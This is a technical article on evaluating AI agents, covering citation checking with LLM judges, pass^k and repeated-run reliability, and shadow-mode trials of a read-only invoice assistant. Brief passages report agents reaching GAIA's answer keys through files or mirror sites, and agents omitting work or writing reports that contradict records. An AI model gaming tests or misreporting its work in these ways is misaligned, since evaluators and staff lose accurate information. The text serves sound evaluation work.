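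The main test may also be smaller than reported. Onweller and colleagues state that they used 130 questions, but every success rate they report is a multiple of 1/30. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 83.3%, for example, is 25 out of 30, and no whole number out of 130 gives that percentage. Each model therefore probably answered 30 questions, or at least not 130. Thirty reports can contain hundreds of citations, but citations in the same report tend to share the same problems, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

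The most important doubt is how much of each source the judge received. Onweller and colleagues cut the source text to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, for the relevance check. They don't mention a cut for the fact check. If they made one, any fact past the cut would have counted as unsupported. Goo and colleagues found that cutting a source to a fixed opening portion inflates the apparent share of unsupported citations "severalfold". Longer searches may also turn up longer documents, so a cut could have caused part of the decline in the depth test.

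The direction of the result is still worth checking in a read-only trial. The invoice company can sort its traces by number of tool calls and see whether citations are worse in the longer runs. But harder questions need more calls, so the company would have to rerun the same questions with a cap on calls to learn whether the calls themselves make citations worse.

### Why DeepResearch Bench reports higher accuracy

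Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported much better citations in *DeepResearch Bench*. They ran four commercial deep research agents on 100 research tasks in April and May 2025. The cited page supported the statement for 78.0% of citations from OpenAI's agent, 81.4% from Google's, 83.6% from Grok's and 90.2% from Perplexity's. For simpler models with web search, the share ranged from 39% to 94%.

The subjects of the questions can't explain much of the difference, because Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from this benchmark. Du and colleagues tested finished commercial agents, while the PwC team ran newer models in its own harness. The scoring also differed. Du and colleagues had a language model extract each statement with its cited source and merge duplicates, which probably avoids checking a citation against sentences it was never meant to cover. Their judge then decided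 whether the page gave sufficient evidence for the statement, which may be an easier standard to meet than a check of every number and date.

The method of averaging also affects the score. Du and colleagues calculate the accuracy of each report and then average the reports. If one report has 2 citations, both good, and another has 100, of which 50 are good, the average of the two reports is 75%, but only 52 of the 102 citations, or 51%, are good. An agent that makes most of its mistakes in long reports will score higher when accuracy is averaged by report. To find out how much each difference contributes, somebody would have to score the same reports both ways.

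Researchers still use these measures. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reports both citation accuracy and "effective citations", the average number of supported citations in a report. The count alone can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Google's agent averaged 111 supported citations per report, but its 81.4% accuracy implies roughly 25 unsupported ones as well. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) objects that DeepResearch Bench evaluates only the final report and not how well the agent searched. In a read-only trial, the trace can be used to assess the search.

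### Checking the judge against people

All these percentages depend on the judge. Goo and colleagues gave five automatic judges the same cited answers, which four open models had written to questions about scientific literature. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. To check the judges, the researchers compared all five with human labels on 208 pairs of a scientific claim and a passage.

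| Judge | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

None of the five judges did well on both bad and good citations. The lenient judge accepted nearly half of the bad citations, and the strict judges rejected at least half of the good ones. Much of the rise from 3% to 18% therefore reflects false alarms.

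These accuracy figures don't carry over from one kind of material to another, so a company can't apply a judge's published error rate to invoices. DeBERTa-NLI accepted only a quarter of the supported claims in the labelled set, but it flagged at most 18% of the citations in the models' answers, so it must have accepted a much larger share of the supported ones there.

The judges also disagreed about which citations were bad. On 300 cited sentences, one judge accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged. A vote among several judges wouldn't necessarily help, because the majority can be wrong too.

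The remedy is to have people grade a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose the invoice company runs a judge on the 180 citations its staff already graded. The judge accepts 147 of the 153 good citations and 9 of the 27 bad ones. It therefore reports that 156 citations (87%) are supported, close to the true 85%, and it agrees with the staff on 165 of the 180 (92%). But it misses a third of the bad citations, which are the ones the company wants to find.

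Raw agreement looks high here because most of the citations are good. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the staff 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, p<sub>e</sub>:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

The company's judge has p<sub>o</sub> = 0.917 and p<sub>e</sub> = 0.757, so its kappa is about 0.66. The judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0. Kappa combines two kinds of error into one number, so the company should also report how many good citations the judge rejected and how many bad ones it accepted.

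Published checks of citation judges against human judgment vary a lot in thoroughness. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in models with web search, checked its judge on all five of the judge's tasks, with 200 samples per task and three human graders per sample. Kappa between the judge and the majority of the graders was 0.79 to 0.88. Du and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 citations, and it agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" ones. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their fact-check judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they report no rate of agreement.

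Two studies of data analysis, rather than citations, offer lessons about using judges. In *D3-Gym* (2026), one person checked 52 of the judge's verdicts on task outputs and disagreed with four, each time because the judge had been too strict. This makes the judge's approvals easier to trust, though 52 is a small sample. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), the judge agreed with people 98.4% of the time on whether individual claims were faithful, but only 76.0% of the time on general quality, so judges seem better suited to narrow questions.

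Goo and colleagues also show how to control the number of bad citations that an imperfect judge misses. The judge must give a score for support, not just a yes or no. The company takes n citations that people have found unsupported and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. To catch at least 90% of future bad citations, it finds the score in position k, where k is (n + 1) × 0.9 rounded up, and sends every citation with that score or lower to a human reviewer. With the 27 bad citations in the example, k is 26.

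The guarantee is an average, and it holds only if future mistakes resemble those in the sample. When Goo and colleagues set the threshold using easy mismatches, such as an unrelated passage from the same paper, it caught only 37% of harder cases, in which the passage was on the subject but did not support the claim. Restoring the 90% rate meant flagging about 46% of all citations in the agents' answers. They advise labelling at least about 200 citations from the system under test. The invoice company should use its assistant's real mistakes for this, not mismatches created by shuffling contracts.

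### Tracing an error to the step that caused it

Developers can't tell from a low recall score what to fix. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors through three open-source deep research systems. These systems divide the work among sub-agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A fact or its citation can get lost at any handover.

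The method starts with a sentence in the final report that lacks adequate support. An LLM judge looks for supporting passages in the material that the orchestrator received, and four kinds of error can come to light:

- The material doesn't fully support the sentence, so the orchestrator made something up.
- The sentence depends on notes that had no citation themselves.
- The notes had citations, but the sentence has none.
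- The sentence has citations but leaves out some that it needs.

If the judge finds none of these errors, the method moves back to the sub-agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the test there.

On 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall of 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Their method traced 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to its orchestrator. About 30% of those errors were made-up content and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which uses one small model throughout, 95% of the errors were made-up content. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model determines the kind of error, but they did not test this by swapping models.

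AI-Q's orchestrator was nevertheless one of its less error-prone parts, with errors in 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher. Hirsch and colleagues point out that much of what the sub-agents write never reaches the report. The tracing method also attributes more errors to the orchestrator because it starts at the end and stops at the first error. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the failure only to the orchestrator. A developer who fixed only the orchestrator might then uncover the researcher's mistakes.

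Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised AI-Q's recall from 64.5% to 69.6%. Giving the orchestrator original excerpts instead of the researcher's notes raised recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The standard errors on the recall figures are 3 to 4 points, so the 5-point gains could be partly luck, but both fixes take little enough effort to be worth trying.

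The tracing also relies on a judge. Its labels matched the human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two human graders working separately. Because about one label in four is wrong, the method is better suited to finding the weakest part of a system than to determining which part was at fault for a particular sentence.

The invoice assistant is a single agent, so it has fewer handovers. Errors can arise when a tool retrieves a record, for example if it cuts off a long contract, or when the agent writes its answer from the tool result. The company can apply the same four labels to the answer and read the tool results directly.

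### Stricter tests on a closed set of records

Onweller and colleagues did not test agents that cite internal documents, so their percentages may not apply to an organisation's own records. But an organisation can test citations to its records more strictly than anyone can test citations to the open web, because it has a complete list of the possible sources.

An audit starts by checking the identifiers. Rao and colleagues observe that retrieval from a known collection rules out invented addresses by construction, but this holds only if the software inserts the references. A model that types them itself can still write an identifier that doesn't exist, such as C-802. A program can catch this immediately by comparing every identifier with the company's list. This check won't catch a mistaken citation of C-280, because that is a real contract with someone else.

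The trace often shows whether the assistant opened the source it cites. If the assistant cites C-280 and no tool call opened it, the citation fails, even if the contract supports the claim. Hirsch and colleagues used their systems' logs to discard web addresses that the systems had never retrieved. They also took each source's text from the log instead of downloading the page again. The invoice company should do the same, because if somebody amends contract C-208 the day after the run, the trace still holds the version that the assistant read.

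The company can also require the assistant to quote the exact passage beside each identifier. A program then checks that the quotation appears word for word in the tool result, and the grader reads one clause instead of a whole contract. A matching quotation doesn't prove that the passage supports the claim. Goo and colleagues found that passages contradicting a claim shared almost as many words with it as supporting passages did. For example, "within 14 days of receipt" and "within 14 days of the invoice date" look nearly identical but can lead to different payment dates.

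Some correct statements do not appear in any source. The assistant calculated "Friday 13 March" from the date of receipt, the 14-day term and the rule about Fridays, so a grader who looked for that date in each of the three sources would reject all three citations. It is better to check a quotation for each of the three facts and have a program recalculate the date. A statement that something is missing, such as "contract C-208 has no payment term", is even harder to check, because the grader has to confirm from the trace that the assistant received the whole contract.

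Suppose the company applies these tests to its 180 citations. Of the 27 bad ones, 4 have an identifier that doesn't exist, 6 point to a record that the assistant never opened, and 5 contain a quotation that doesn't match. A program can find these 15 without a judge. In the other 12, the assistant quotes a real passage that doesn't support the statement, so somebody has to read them.

The trace also shows that 8 of the 153 good citations point to records the assistant never opened. The 8 statements are correct and their sources support them, but the assistant could not have known that. If the company counts these citations as failures, precision falls from 85% to 81% and recall from 76.5% to 72.5%. It should report both sets of figures.

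## What repeated runs can prove and what they have found

A test that asks each question once, like the scoring of the invoice assistant's 100 complete tasks, measures the agent's average accuracy but can't show whether it would get the same questions right again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent asked the same question twice can call different tools and reach a different answer.

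### One run and five runs

Suppose two agents each answer about 60 of 100 questions correctly. The steady agent gets the same 60 right and the same 40 wrong every time. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of success on every question. The table shows the expected results.

| Of 100 questions (illustrative) | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right in a single run | 60 | 60 |
| Right in all five runs | 60 | 8 |
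| Right in at least one of five runs | 60 | 99 |

You can't tell these agents apart from a single run, but they need different treatment. A developer can study the steady agent's 40 failures, and staff can learn which questions to avoid. Nobody can list the questions to avoid with the erratic agent, because its failures change from run to run.

Rerunning questions is a poor way to measure an agent's average score, though. If the company has 500 runs and asks the steady agent 100 questions five times each, the standard error of its average is about 4.9 percentage points, because the reruns add no information. Asking 500 different questions once each lowers it to 2.2 points. A benchmark that runs each task once, as AGENTABSTAIN does, can therefore compare average scores well, but it can't show how stable any single result is.

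### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails each run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance that it gets through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

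| Independent runs without a failure | The true failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first two rows use the exact equation, because 3/n is too rough for so few runs. After 200 clean runs, the invoice assistant could still fail on up to 1.5% of questions. If staff ask it 1,000 questions a month, that is up to 15 wrong answers. One failure in the 200 runs raises the bound to about 2.4%.

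The company should fix the number of runs in advance. If it keeps restarting the count after failures, without changing the agent, until it gets 200 clean runs, the bound no longer holds. The bound also rises if the grader misses failures. If the grader catches only two thirds of them, the true failure rate could still be up to about 2.2% after 200 passing runs.

Most trials therefore have too few runs to demonstrate very high reliability. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that unpredictable failures stop mattering only when an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting reaches 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. Demonstrating 99.9% takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, and demonstrating 99.999% takes about 300,000.

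### Reruns and twins are not independent

The 3/n rule requires independent runs, and reruns of one task aren't independent. If contract C-208 is easy to read, the assistant will probably read it correctly ten times out of ten. Those ten runs show how reliably it reads C-208, but they are very weak evidence of how it will do on the next contract.

A standard correction for such clusters gives a rough effective number of runs:

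effective runs = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task. Suppose the company's 200 clean runs consist of 20 tasks run ten times each. If ρ is 0, they count as 200 runs. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 36 and the bound rises to 8%. If ρ is 1, they count as 20 and the bound is 14%. Estimating ρ requires some failures, which a clean record doesn't have, so the cautious choice is to count tasks instead of runs.

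The two tasks in a pair have the same problem. The company's 100 pairs contain 200 tasks, but both tasks in a pair use the same invoice and supplier, so an odd contract layout could make the assistant fail both. If the assistant passes every pair, that counts as 100 successes, not 200, and gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate of failed pairs. Even that bound may be too low if 30 of the pairs use contracts written from one supplier's template.

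### pass^k and pass@k

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of repeated success called pass^k. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate runs of a task, averaged across tasks. To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, then C(c, k) is the number of those picks that contain only successes. The estimate for the task is

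pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose the invoice assistant gets the date for invoice 4471 right in 8 of 10 runs, and the company wants to know the chance of three correct answers in a row. There are 120 ways to pick three runs from ten, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the observed 80% gives 51%, which overestimates on average because random errors in the observed rate raise its cube more than they lower it.

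The older measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k runs. In the same example it is 100%, because only two runs failed and any three must include a success. It suits a programmer who can test several versions of a program and keep one that works. An employee who asks the invoice assistant for a payment date usually asks once and can't recognise a wrong answer, so the company should report pass^k.

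The two names are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of how pass^k falls as tasks get longer, labels one of Yao and colleagues' pass^8 results "pass@8". The result is GPT-4o's pass^8 of about 25% on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at these tasks, so its pass@8 must be at least that high.

The 25% is low, but if GPT-4o had the same 61% chance of passing every task, it would have passed all eight runs on only about 2% of them. It must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Because success rates vary between tasks, a tester has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging.

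In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, so the conversation varies between runs even though the request stays the same. The invoice company would see less variation if it sent the same typed question each time. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by the single-run success rate, which would give 0.58 for the assistant's results on invoice 4471.

*VitaBench* (2025) chose its number of runs by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from a set of 32 runs and measuring how far the sample averages differed from the average of all 32. The invoice company could do the same on a few tasks before choosing how many runs to use for the rest.

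### How reliability moved as accuracy rose

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, provides the broadest evidence on repeated runs. The first version, published in February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers chose twelve measures under four headings from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

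| Heading | What the study measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, types of action, order of actions and cost |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, format changes or rewording, compared with accuracy before |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the worst breach is |

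The overall reliability score is the average of the first three headings. Safety stays separate, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The models attempted GAIA's 165 questions, which require web browsing, files or code, and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The other 24 were left out because other researchers had found errors in them. Each model ran each task five times, with one harness per benchmark. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. The results still varied from run to run because of effects such as rounding differences on busy servers. A company therefore still needs reruns when the temperature is zero.

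Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that the latest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that progress on reliability isn't necessarily slow just because accuracy is improving faster. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the last.

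### Counting the tasks with mixed results

The study scores each task's outcome consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The February version mistakenly gave every split a score of 0, so the range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser and colleagues reported in it was effectively the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. The other 25% to 70% of tasks, depending on the model, had mixed results.

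The corrected scores are harder to interpret, but for τ-bench they can be converted back into numbers of tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give accuracies that match a whole number of successes out of 78 but not out of 130, so each of the 26 tasks was probably run three times, not five. If so, the counts in the last three columns follow from the accuracy and consistency scores.

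| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Solved every time | Mixed | Failed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |

GPT-5.5 has only one fewer mixed task than GPT-5.2, which is too small a difference to mean anything. But there were about six more tasks that it solved in every run. Its pass^3 is around 70%, compared with just under 50% for GPT-5.2, and most users would call that a large gain in reliability. The study's measure doesn't reflect this gain because it scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's score of 0.761 comes mostly from tasks it failed every time.

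Outcome consistency shows whether failures follow a pattern that a developer could find and fix, while pass^k shows how often staff can count on a correct answer. The invoice company should probably report both, along with the number of mixed tasks.

Three runs also miss some of the instability. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task will pass all three runs about half the time, so a few of the tasks "solved every time" would probably fail in a fourth or fifth run.

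Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

### Route and cost

The study compares the routes of different runs by how often each type of action occurs and by the order of the actions. Suppose the invoice assistant reads the invoice, the contract and the policy in one run, and the invoice, the policy and the contract in the next. Each type of action occurs equally often in both runs, so they score 1 on the first measure. For order, the study counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other (here two) and divides by the length of the longer sequence (here three). The score is 1 minus the result, or 0.33.

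Agents generally scored higher on the types of action than on the order. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for types and 0.82 for order. For an agent that only reads, a change of order is often harmless, as it is in this example. A change in the types of action deserves more attention, because it could mean that the assistant skipped the policy in some runs.

The study also measures how much the use of money, time, calls to the model and other resources varies across runs of the same task. GPT-5.5's score of 0.84 on τ-bench corresponds roughly to a standard deviation of 17% of the average. The spread was noticeably wider on GAIA's open-ended questions, so a company that plans to let its agent search widely shouldn't base a budget on one run per question.

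### Reworded requests

To test rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each request as a hurried person would, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. As with renamed parameters, the score is the share of the original accuracy that remains, capped at 1. Across both benchmarks, the 15 agents in Princeton's table score between 0.76 and 0.96.

Rewording did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench, where most of the leading models lost little. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's small set of tools limits the damage from a misreading, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead to an entirely different web search. The invoice assistant has only four tools, so it should be closer to τ-bench.

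Some of the measured loss may come from the test rather than the agents. The protocol doesn't describe any human check that the rewritten requests kept every detail, and GAIA accepts only answers that match the expected one almost exactly. A good agent would fail if, for example, the rewrite dropped an instruction about units. The cap also lowers the average score because it discards chance gains but not chance losses. A weak agent can still score well because it has little accuracy to lose, so Claude 3 Haiku gets a perfect score for rewording on τ-bench with an accuracy of 20.5%.

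The invoice company can avoid losing details by collecting real questions from staff and having an accountant confirm that each reworded version has the same answer. It should include some very short questions, such as "4471 last pay date??"

### Tool faults

Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when Rabanser and colleagues injected tool faults such as timeouts, server errors and refused connections. They find it surprising that models handle technical failures so well yet have trouble with changes in wording.

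In the fault test, the software selected 20% of tool calls for a fault, but in the published pseudocode it retries each of these calls up to three times before the agent sees a fault. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the code ran as published, a fault reached the agent in only about 2% of calls, and the good scores are weak evidence of how agents cope when tools fail often.

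Most of those faults were also easy to notice, because they produced an error message. Incomplete data made up 5% of the faults and affected about one call in 1,000. It is more dangerous for the invoice assistant, because a total from a cut-off list of invoices looks normal. The company can test for this by cutting off the result of one tool call in a copy of the system and checking whether the assistant mentions the gap. The test should use a fixed set of tasks, since random faults at a low rate may never affect the call that matters.

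The study changed the format of dates, among other things. A company can copy this test, but it has to choose formats that can be read only one way. If a tool starts to return 2 March 2026 as "03/02/2026", an assistant might read it as 3 February, but many of the staff would make the same mistake.

### Whether stated confidence predicts success

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. They checked the ratings for calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures.

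The invoice company needs discrimination more than calibration. If the assistant is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help staff decide which answers to check.

Recent models are better calibrated, but their discrimination, or ability to rate successes above failures, improved only on τ-bench, where it had been low. On GAIA it stagnated or got worse. For most models on τ-bench, keeping only the most confident answers worked no better than keeping a random selection, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Given one success and one failure, GPT-5.5 rated the success higher about 72% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

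Some of the improvement in calibration may reflect higher accuracy. On τ-bench, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 67 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku, 27 for GPT-5.2 and 11 for GPT-5.5. The study describes severe overconfidence in all agents on this benchmark. If these three were overconfident throughout, adding the gap to the accuracy gives their average stated confidence, which comes to 88%, 88% and roughly 90%. The gap would then be smaller for the newer models because they were more accurate, since stated confidence was nearly the same for all three.

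The same effect raises the overall reliability score. The score's predictability component is the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always states 90% confidence scores 0.51 if it is right 40% of the time and 0.83 if it is right 80% of the time. Part of the small rise in reliability over the two years may therefore come from higher accuracy, which makes the researchers' main conclusion look stronger.

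A company that wants to flag individual answers that may be wrong could run each question three times and have a person review any question where the answers differ. This costs three times as much, but it doesn't depend on the model's rating of its own work.

### Errors that stay the same in every run

Reruns can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the assistant assumes 30 days whenever the payment clause in C-208 is blank, all ten runs will produce the same date, but it will still be a guess. Only a comparison with the right answer reveals the problem, and one run is enough for that.

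Cheating can also look like reliability, because an agent that copies the answer passes in every run. Princeton's team found that agents could sometimes reach GAIA's answers, either in a file they had access to or on websites that host copies. The researchers have since closed these routes, but somebody had to read the traces to find them, which more runs would not have done.

An error in the answer key has the opposite effect and makes a good agent fail every time. To find such errors, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and rechecked the tasks it rarely or never solved. The invoice company should do the same, starting with any task that the assistant fails in every run. This method won't find an error in the key if the agent gives the same wrong answer.

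Repeating a test also provides no information about questions that aren't in it. Suppose 5% of staff questions concern credit notes, the company's 200 independent test questions include none, and the assistant passes them all. Its failure rate on the other 95% could still be up to 1.5%, and if it gets every credit note question wrong, its overall failure rate could be as high as 6.4%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that decisions about deploying an agent can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. If the company has money for another 200 runs, it would probably learn more from 200 new questions written by someone in another department than from repeating the old ones.

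## Observation of agents in read-only use

Real requests are a good source of questions that nobody thought to put in a test. An organisation can collect these questions in a live trial, where the agent still has read-only access but works on current requests and records. At first, nobody acts on its answers. Later, staff see the answers and check them before using them.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, an agent runs on live requests but nobody acts on its output. Staff handle the requests as usual and, ideally, never see the agent's answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests shadow mode for high-risk uses in clinical and research software because it lets an organisation assess accuracy without putting patients at risk. It also says shadow mode can show the effect on workflow, but this is doubtful if staff never see the answers.

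At the invoice company, the accounts team answers questions by email. For four weeks, the company copies each question to the assistant as it arrives. If the assistant ran a week later, somebody might have amended the contract by then, and a mismatch with the team's reply would be weak evidence of an error.

The team's replies give the company something to compare with the assistant's answers, with almost no extra work. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes the same benefit in a system for auditing waybills, the documents that travel with shipments. Human auditors kept reviewing every case, and their decisions served as the correct answers. But the system gave the auditors a reference answer, which they might have copied. Its results are also weak evidence about agents, because the version in service ran on fixed rules and didn't call a language model.

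Staff make mistakes too. Suppose, as an illustrative example, that the company receives 800 requests and the assistant's answer matches the team's reply in 680 of them. An accountant checks the other 120 against the records and finds that the assistant was wrong in 84 and the team in 27. The records don't settle the remaining 9. The accountant also has to check some of the matches, because the team and the assistant can make the same mistake. In a random sample of 100 matches, 3 are wrong, which suggests about 20 errors among the 680. Leaving aside the 9 unclear cases, the assistant was wrong on about 104 of the 800 requests, or 13%. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true figure could be from about 11% to 18%.

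The company learns little from shadow mode about how the assistant handles conversations. If an employee writes about "the March invoice" and the assistant asks which one, nobody replies and the run ends. A grader can judge whether the question was necessary, but not whether the assistant would have used the reply correctly.

### Answers that staff check

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends a limited rollout when staff start to see the answers, with careful monitoring and stopping criteria that the organisation sets in advance. The invoice company might start with five experienced accountants and stop at once if the assistant shows anyone a record they aren't allowed to see.

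The accountants' corrections are useful, but they aren't a good measure of accuracy. Someone who has just read a plausible answer may look only for evidence that it is right. The company therefore also needs graders who work out the answer before they see the assistant's version:

1. The company draws a random sample of requests, including ones where staff accepted the answer.
2. A grader receives only the request and the records as they stood at the time, and writes an answer with sources.
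3. The grader saves that answer, then opens the trace and compares the two.
4. If they differ, a second person decides which is right.

This order matters most for ambiguous questions. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) asks reviewers to grade whether the agent understood the question, used the right data and calculations, and interpreted the results without making unsupported claims about causes. For example, in the question "How much did we spend with Acme last quarter?", the quarter could be calendar or financial, and the total could include or exclude tax. A grader who starts from the records will probably notice the ambiguity, while one who starts from the agent's answer may adopt its interpretation without noticing the alternatives.

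Suppose staff see 600 answers over the next four weeks and correct 30 of them (5%). The graders check a random 150 of the 600 and find 18 wrong (12%), of which staff had corrected only 6. Based on the correction rate alone, the assistant would seem 95% accurate, but the graders' sample gives a better estimate of 88%. Eighteen errors are too few to estimate precisely what share of mistakes staff catch. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 59%, and even at 59% staff would miss about four in ten.

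Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems and conducted 20 case studies. They found that 74% of agents in production depend mainly on human evaluation, and that 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, few enough for a grader to read the whole trace.

### What to record

| Record | Where it appears | How it can mislead |
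|---|---|---|
| Corrections | Staff edit or reject an answer | Staff miss errors, or change only the wording |
| Unanswered requests | The agent abstains, runs out of time or stops partway | Abstaining is right if the records are incomplete |
| Needless questions | The agent asks for something its tools could have retrieved | A question can look needless to a grader who knows the supplier |
| Unsupported citations | A grader compares each citation with the tool result | Staff rarely report a bad citation if the answer is right |
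| Attempts to call a forbidden tool | The trace shows the call and the refusal | The count stays at zero if the agent can't see the tool |

The count of forbidden calls will probably be low. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a benchmark that put ten models in simulated public-service work, found that the models rarely probed the limits of their access. Their main failures were leaving out work and writing reports that contradicted the records. So the invoice company should also count the runs in which the assistant skipped a record it needed. The findings also suggest that a model that behaves well when it has material to work on can behave differently when it has almost none, so the graders should include some requests about new suppliers with nearly empty files.

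The company can turn requests that went wrong into test tasks for the next version of the assistant. It should change the names, amounts and account numbers first, because a test built from live records is as sensitive as the records. For this reason, *Read and Ignore* uses scenarios written for the study instead of copies of a municipality's files.

### Questions to company databases

Few published accounts of agents in live, mainly read-only use include counts, and most of those that do come from the agents' developers. These counts tend to measure how much people used the agent, or whether they liked it, more than whether its answers were right.

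The longest-running example is a chatbot that helps employees write database queries, described in *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025). It searches a map of the company's tables and documentation, drafts a query and can repair a faulty one. The user then decides whether to paste the code into the query editor. The chatbot went live in July 2024 and has had more than 300 users a week. Users pasted its code in a third of the sessions. Its queries were rated "very good" or "excellent" by 39% of users and at least "passes" (usable with some modifications) by 95%.

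About 20% of one week's users return the next week. If usage is steady at 300 users a week, about 240 of them did not use the chatbot the week before. Most employees may only occasionally need a query, or many may have tried the chatbot and given up for a while. The usage figures are consistent with both. The developers also cut the share of queries that failed to compile from 34% to 4%, but a query that runs can still count the wrong thing. Employees who know the query language can catch some of these errors by reading the code, whereas the invoice assistant's users see only a date and some citations.

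*AgentOnto* (2026) reports on one week of live use at a consumer manufacturer, where the agent analysed market data and about 437 million reports from devices. Fifteen customer accounts completed 144 sessions, and the system performed 918 data operations, or about six per session. It finished 90% of its responses within 46 seconds. These figures show that people could use the system and that it was reasonably fast, but they don't measure whether the totals it returned were correct.

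### Searching for faults in live systems

Read-only access suits agents that investigate faults, because they can search logs and measurements for the cause of a failure without changing anything. *AURA* (2026) describes agents that look for problems in a live recommender system (software that suggests products or videos). Every agent has read-only access to the stored data. A later stage writes code, but only in an isolated copy, and a named engineer is responsible for any change that goes live.

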